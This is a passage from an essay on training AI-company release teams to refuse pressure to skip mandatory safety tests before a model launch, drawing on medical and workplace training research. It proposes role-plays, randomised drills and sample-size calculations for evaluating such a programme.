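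The median effect of training on injuries, illnesses and symptoms was −0.04, which is close to zero. The Institute for Work & Health's *Training promotes safer practices* (2012) therefore recommends training as part of a larger safety programme and warns that it will not necessarily prevent injuries by itself. An office worker can adjust her chair exactly as she was taught and still get a sore neck from eight hours at a screen. Likewise, better training would not fix tests that miss a danger, so an AI developer's staff could run every required test and still release a dangerous model.

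Robson and colleagues also looked at trials that directly compared more and less active courses, and found that the more active ones improved behaviour by only 0.06 standard deviations more. That result is weak evidence against practice, because it came from three studies of single sessions, two of them very short and about hearing protection. Still, a company should not assume that adding a role-play will triple its course's effect.

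*A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined results from 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017), which drew on a later and larger body of research, concluded that professional, focused programmes built around workshops were especially effective. It also found considerable problems with many of the measures that researchers had used to judge success. An easy final questionnaire, for example, can make a course look more effective than it is.

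### Which decisions to rehearse

Training specialists use "transfer" to mean how far people apply at work what they learned in a course. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* distinguishes near transfer, to tasks very similar to those in the course, from far transfer, to tasks that differ from them. It also separates keeping a skill over time from applying it in a new setting. A tester who has practised refusing to skip a test would need only near transfer to refuse the same request before a launch, but far transfer to object when an engineer gives an unreleased model access to the company's network.

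In *Transfer of Training*, Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010) reviewed 89 studies and noted that researchers measured transfer inconsistently and reached very different results. Given that uncertainty, rehearsing the decision people will face is safer than teaching a general principle and hoping they apply it.

The best decisions to rehearse are those where the rule is clear, the pressure is predictable and the person can do something about it, such as a request to skip a required test shortly before a launch. Rehearsal is less suited to errors that nobody is pressured to make, such as misconfiguring a test environment. When a rule is vague, staff need to practise asking for a ruling early, because rehearsing a refusal is little use if they do not know whether to refuse.

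### Learning to contradict a superior

Hospitals have long tried to teach staff to speak up when a senior colleague makes a mistake, with mixed results. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomised trial of a workshop on speaking up, held with practising anaesthetists at a simulation centre in Boston. The workshop did not make them better at speaking up when a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthetist caused a problem.

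People early in their careers may be easier to teach. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, describes two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training. In three others, more participants said they felt able to speak up, which is weaker evidence. The exam for investment advisers also had the most effect on people new to the industry, so a company may get the most from training new staff before they learn to go along with shortcuts.

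*Reducing preventable adverse events in obstetrics by improving interprofessional communication skills* reports a significant fall in preventable harm to patients after communication training that included role-plays about hierarchy. The improvement was clearest for diagnostic errors and the position of mothers during birth, both of which the training had covered. But the training also taught structured handovers and repeating instructions back, so the role-plays may have contributed little.

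Much of this training teaches junior staff to challenge their superiors bluntly, which many will not do. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* examines simulated births in which staff with little authority were reluctant to contradict a doctor who was making poor decisions. The most common reason they gave was that the patient was awake and could hear them. Office staff can face a similar problem when a customer is on the call or the chief executive is in the meeting. Staff should therefore practise asking a polite question that has the same effect as a refusal. For example, a tester can hold up a release without accusing anyone by asking where to find the missing result and not signing until she sees it.

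Superiors need practice too. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises earlier research for concentrating on the courage of subordinates and neglecting how leaders keep them silent. In that study, obstetricians made errors or behaved unprofessionally at five points in a simulation, and the other participants didn't know that this was scripted. In later interviews, twelve obstetricians discussed how their own behaviour encouraged or discouraged challenges. The study fits the leader-led method that Warner and colleagues used in Iraq, and suggests that a manager should play the person whom staff practise refusing. As at Wells Fargo, a manager who wants shortcuts may teach staff how to take them, so someone from outside the team should be present.

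Staff also need an easy way to pass on a concern. Some front-line staff may stay silent even in hospitals that firmly oppose retaliation. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes a hospital that gave nurses a simple matrix for escalating concerns. It concludes that communication training alone is not enough and that the matrix appears to help. The evidence came from a voluntary survey, and nurses who liked the matrix may have been more likely to respond.

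### How quickly the skill fades

No one knows how long people stay good at refusing shortcuts after training. Park found that corporate classes affected conduct for two months, but most research on how training fades concerns physical skills. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in managing an emergency airway declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* finds no consensus, because some studies report that skills last 14 months and others that performance has already dropped at six months.

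A written test can miss a decline in practical skill. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students who had trained to revive newborn babies returned for a second refresher two months after the first. Their average practical score had fallen from 16.3 to 14.8, while their average knowledge score had risen from 16.6 to 17.6. Similarly, an AI developer that only asks staff to name the required tests could fail to notice that they have become worse at refusing to skip one.

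Spreading practice out seems to help. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a review of CPR training, found that people kept their skills better after spaced sessions than after one long one, though many of the studies were short and at risk of bias. In one trial that Robson and colleagues reviewed, seven sessions over three years protected nursing students' skin 0.60 standard deviations better than an information sheet did. The students who attended the sessions also got far more teaching, so repetition may not be the whole reason.

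*Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* distinguishes short, frequent maintenance sessions from boosters, which are longer and come after a skill has begun to fade. A release team could use both by rehearsing briefly before each launch, when pressure is about to rise, and repeating the full session less often.

### A programme for a release team

Suppose an AI developer has release teams of ten people. Its safety framework requires a test of whether each new model can help someone break into computers. Two days before a launch, one team has not finished the test. Its manager points out that the previous version passed, and asks a tester to record the test as complete and run it the following week.

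The training session lasts 90 minutes. The manager leads it, and the company's safety officer, the named official who decides on exceptions, attends.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The manager lists the tests that the next launch requires and explains that only the safety officer can waive one. He admits that he may ask for a shortcut himself, and tells the team to refuse if he does. |
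| 10–25 | The team sorts short cases into shortcuts and legitimate changes. The cases include testing an older version of the model, halving the number of trials, recording an unfinished test as passed and dropping an optional test. |
| 25–50 | The manager makes the request, and each tester takes a turn at answering. She names the missing test, withholds her sign-off and calls the safety officer. |
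| 50–70 | The request gets harder to refuse. The manager only hints at what he wants, a colleague takes his side, or the safety officer doesn't answer and the tester has to find the deputy. The manager then swaps places with a tester. |
| 70–90 | The team discusses what made refusing difficult. The safety officer writes down the obstacles that only the company can remove and reports back within two weeks. |

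The hints matter because real superiors seldom give an openly improper order. The sorting exercise is important too, since a tester who objects to every change will soon lose her colleagues' support.

Practising a phone call is pointless if the person who answers has no power. Before the first session, the company should therefore put the following in writing:

- Any tester may withhold sign-off when a required result is missing, and the release software will not proceed without it.
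- A tester may pause the release for up to 24 hours without her manager's permission. Only the safety officer can end or extend the pause.
- The safety officer and a deputy work outside the product division, and one of them is always on call in the two weeks before a launch.
- The safety officer gives any waiver in writing, with reasons that the whole team can read.
- Someone outside the product division checks the next performance review of anyone who has paused a release. An honest mistake does not count against them.

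The company also has to change its targets because, in the decision model, even well-trained people break a rule when they gain enough from breaking it.

For the release team, this means managers should not lose a bonus or promotion because a required test delayed a launch. The launch plan should also reserve more time than the test normally takes. If the test needs three days and the plan allows three, a single computer failure will lead someone to ask for a shortcut. The company should not expect the training to hold if it keeps its old launch targets. It should also not set a target for the number of tests completed, because that would reward staff for recording tests they had not finished, as US Army units did with mandatory training.

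A reasonable schedule for refreshers would be:

- the full session four to six weeks before a team's first launch
- a 15-minute rehearsal about a week before every launch, using the actual list of required tests
- another short rehearsal if two months pass without a launch
- the full session once a year, and whenever the company changes who can waive a test
- the full session for new staff before they receive the right to sign off a test

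The two-month interval is drawn from Park's result, and the research on medical skills does not contradict it. But it is still a guess. A company could test it by randomly assigning some teams to rehearse every two months and others every four.

### Testing the programme with drills

Real requests to skip a test are rare, and the people involved have reason to hide them. The company can create similar requests in drills, as hospitals do. In *U Can't Touch This* (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022), a study presented at a conference on medical simulation, a doctor deliberately broke minor hygiene rules while anaesthesia teams worked on a manikin. Each team did the exercise twice. Between the two rounds, all the teams received information about hygiene, and some also discussed what stopped them from speaking up and learned a simple way to do it. Because every team heard the rules again, any difference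 between the two groups would come from the training in speaking up.

The developer can do the same by having a computer put all its release teams in random order and training the first half. The other teams receive a written list of the required tests and take the training later. Managers are more likely to agree to the trial because every team eventually gets the training. Six weeks after the first half finish, everyone in both groups faces a drill during preparations for a launch. The developer has to settle any question about the basic effect before the second half are trained, because after that it has no untrained group for comparison.

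Each team member should receive the request separately but on the same day, before they can warn one another. If a team of ten faced one request together and gave one answer, the researchers would have one result instead of ten and would need several times as many staff.

The request has to be convincing. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors who played doctors tended to be dismissive when they should have been authoritative, and sometimes delivered a key phrase at the wrong time. The facilitators wondered whether the lack of aggression had made it easier for students to object. The developer could avoid some of these problems by having managers send an identical message through the team's usual channel.

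Before the trial starts, the researchers should define what counts as a shortcut. A person takes a shortcut if, within four hours of the request, she records the missing test as complete or signs off the release without a waiver from the safety officer. Asking for a waiver does not count. The researchers should also send some legitimate requests, such as a proposal to drop an optional test. Otherwise a course that taught people to refuse everything would look like a complete success. Whoever scores the responses should not know which teams took the training.

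The main result should be the intention-to-treat effect. Researchers could also use attendance lists from the trainees to estimate the effect on those trained.

The researchers should then compare the drill results with records of real releases. The testing software can record when each test started and finished, how many trials it ran and which version of the model it used. If trained teams do better in drills but still release models before their tests finish, the training has taught them to recognise drills. There will be too few releases to measure a small improvement, but a large difference between how teams behave in drills and in real releases should be visible.

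### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 20 per cent of untrained staff take the shortcut, and the company wants to detect a fall to 12 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If everyone behaved independently, the number of people needed in each group would be:

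n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share who take the shortcut without training and p₂ the share who take it with training. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.12:

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 326

But people in one team share a manager and talk to each other, so ten members of the same team provide less information than ten people from different teams. The correction is:

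design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between members of the same team, which ranges from 0 if they are no more alike than members of different teams to 1 if they all respond identically. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The trial then needs about 472 people in each group, which rounds up to 48 teams, for a total of 96 teams and 960 people.

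The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Shortcuts without training | Shortcuts with training | Within-team correlation | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 0.05 | 472 |
| 20% | 12% | 0.20 | 912 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.05 | 1,041 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.05 | 105 |

A correlation of 0.20 is plausible if the manager's attitude largely decides what the team does. The company should therefore run a small pilot to estimate the correlation and the rate of shortcuts before setting the size of the trial. It should also recruit a few spare teams, since some will dissolve or postpone their launches.

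### What a smaller company can still learn

Few AI developers have 960 people in release teams. A company with 60, in six teams, could put only 30 in each group. Even if training cut shortcuts from 20 per cent to none, the formula would require about 46 per group. A trial in this company could easily fail to detect the benefit of a very good course.

The company can still estimate how common the problem is. If 12 of the 60 took the shortcut in a drill, the true rate would probably lie between about 8 and 32 per cent, after allowing for similarity within teams. That range is wide, but even 8 per cent would justify action in a company that believes nobody skips tests. If none of the 60 took it, the true rate in such drills would probably be below about 7 per cent.

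The company can learn more by asking people why they responded as they did. A tester who did not know that the test was mandatory needs a clearer list of mandatory tests. One who called the safety officer and got no answer needs a better rota of safety officers, and one who feared for her promotion needs a different manager or different targets. A single drill can also reveal a problem that the company can fix without statistics, such as an out-of-date emergency number.

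Comparing the same staff before and after a course can be misleading, because one drill may be harder to resist than the other, as some of the hospital's fake phishing emails were. The company can keep an easier second drill from looking like an improvement by preparing two versions and randomly choosing which half of the staff gets which version first. Other changes in the company could still affect the results.

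Several companies could also run the trial together. Eight developers with 12 release teams each would have the necessary 96. Each company would randomly assign its own teams, so differences between companies could not be mistaken for an effect of training. The companies would have to agree on one definition of a shortcut and send anonymous results to an outside body. Rivals might hesitate, but they would not need to share anything about their models.

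### Objections to drills

Drills can damage trust because the manager deceives his staff, and a person who gives in to the pressure may feel that the company trapped her. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, employees of an AI developer could also suspect that a drill was a test of loyalty.

The company can reduce this harm by announcing, without giving dates, that drills will take place in the next six months, and by telling each participant the truth the same day. Managers should see only group results, and nobody should face discipline for failing. Employees should help design the drills, and senior executives should face them too. Advance notice will probably make everybody more careful, so the drills may understate how often people take shortcuts at other times. That error is worth accepting to avoid testing staff in secret.

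Drills also give a dishonest manager an excuse. If a tester refuses a genuine request to skip a test, the manager can claim the request was only a drill. The safety officer should therefore write the list of drills in advance and let the tester check it afterwards. The officer must also make sure the real test runs before the launch, whatever the tester does in the drill.

Some staff will learn to refuse the requests they practise without learning to resist pressure more generally. Part of the purpose of training is to make a familiar request easier to refuse, but someone who has refused it five times may still not recognise a different shortcut. The researchers can check for this by leaving one type of request out of the training, such as a request to give an unreleased model network access before a review, and then testing staff on it. If trained staff do better only on the request they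 practised, the company has to rehearse other decisions separately.

Lawyers may advise against running these drills, because a result showing that a fifth of staff would skip a required test could help a regulator or claimant argue that the company knew about the danger. In California, a large developer can also be fined for failing to comply with its own safety framework. But a drill is not itself a breach if the required test still takes place. American prosecutors already ask whether companies have measured how training affects behaviour, and a company that finds a problem and fixes it can show them better evidence than a list of completed courses. Publishing only the combined results of several companies would lower the risk further.

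These replies do not remove the legal risk, which is greatest for a company that measures a high rate of shortcuts and then does nothing. Before its first drill, a company should decide who will act on a bad result, and should set aside money and time in the launch schedule for that work.
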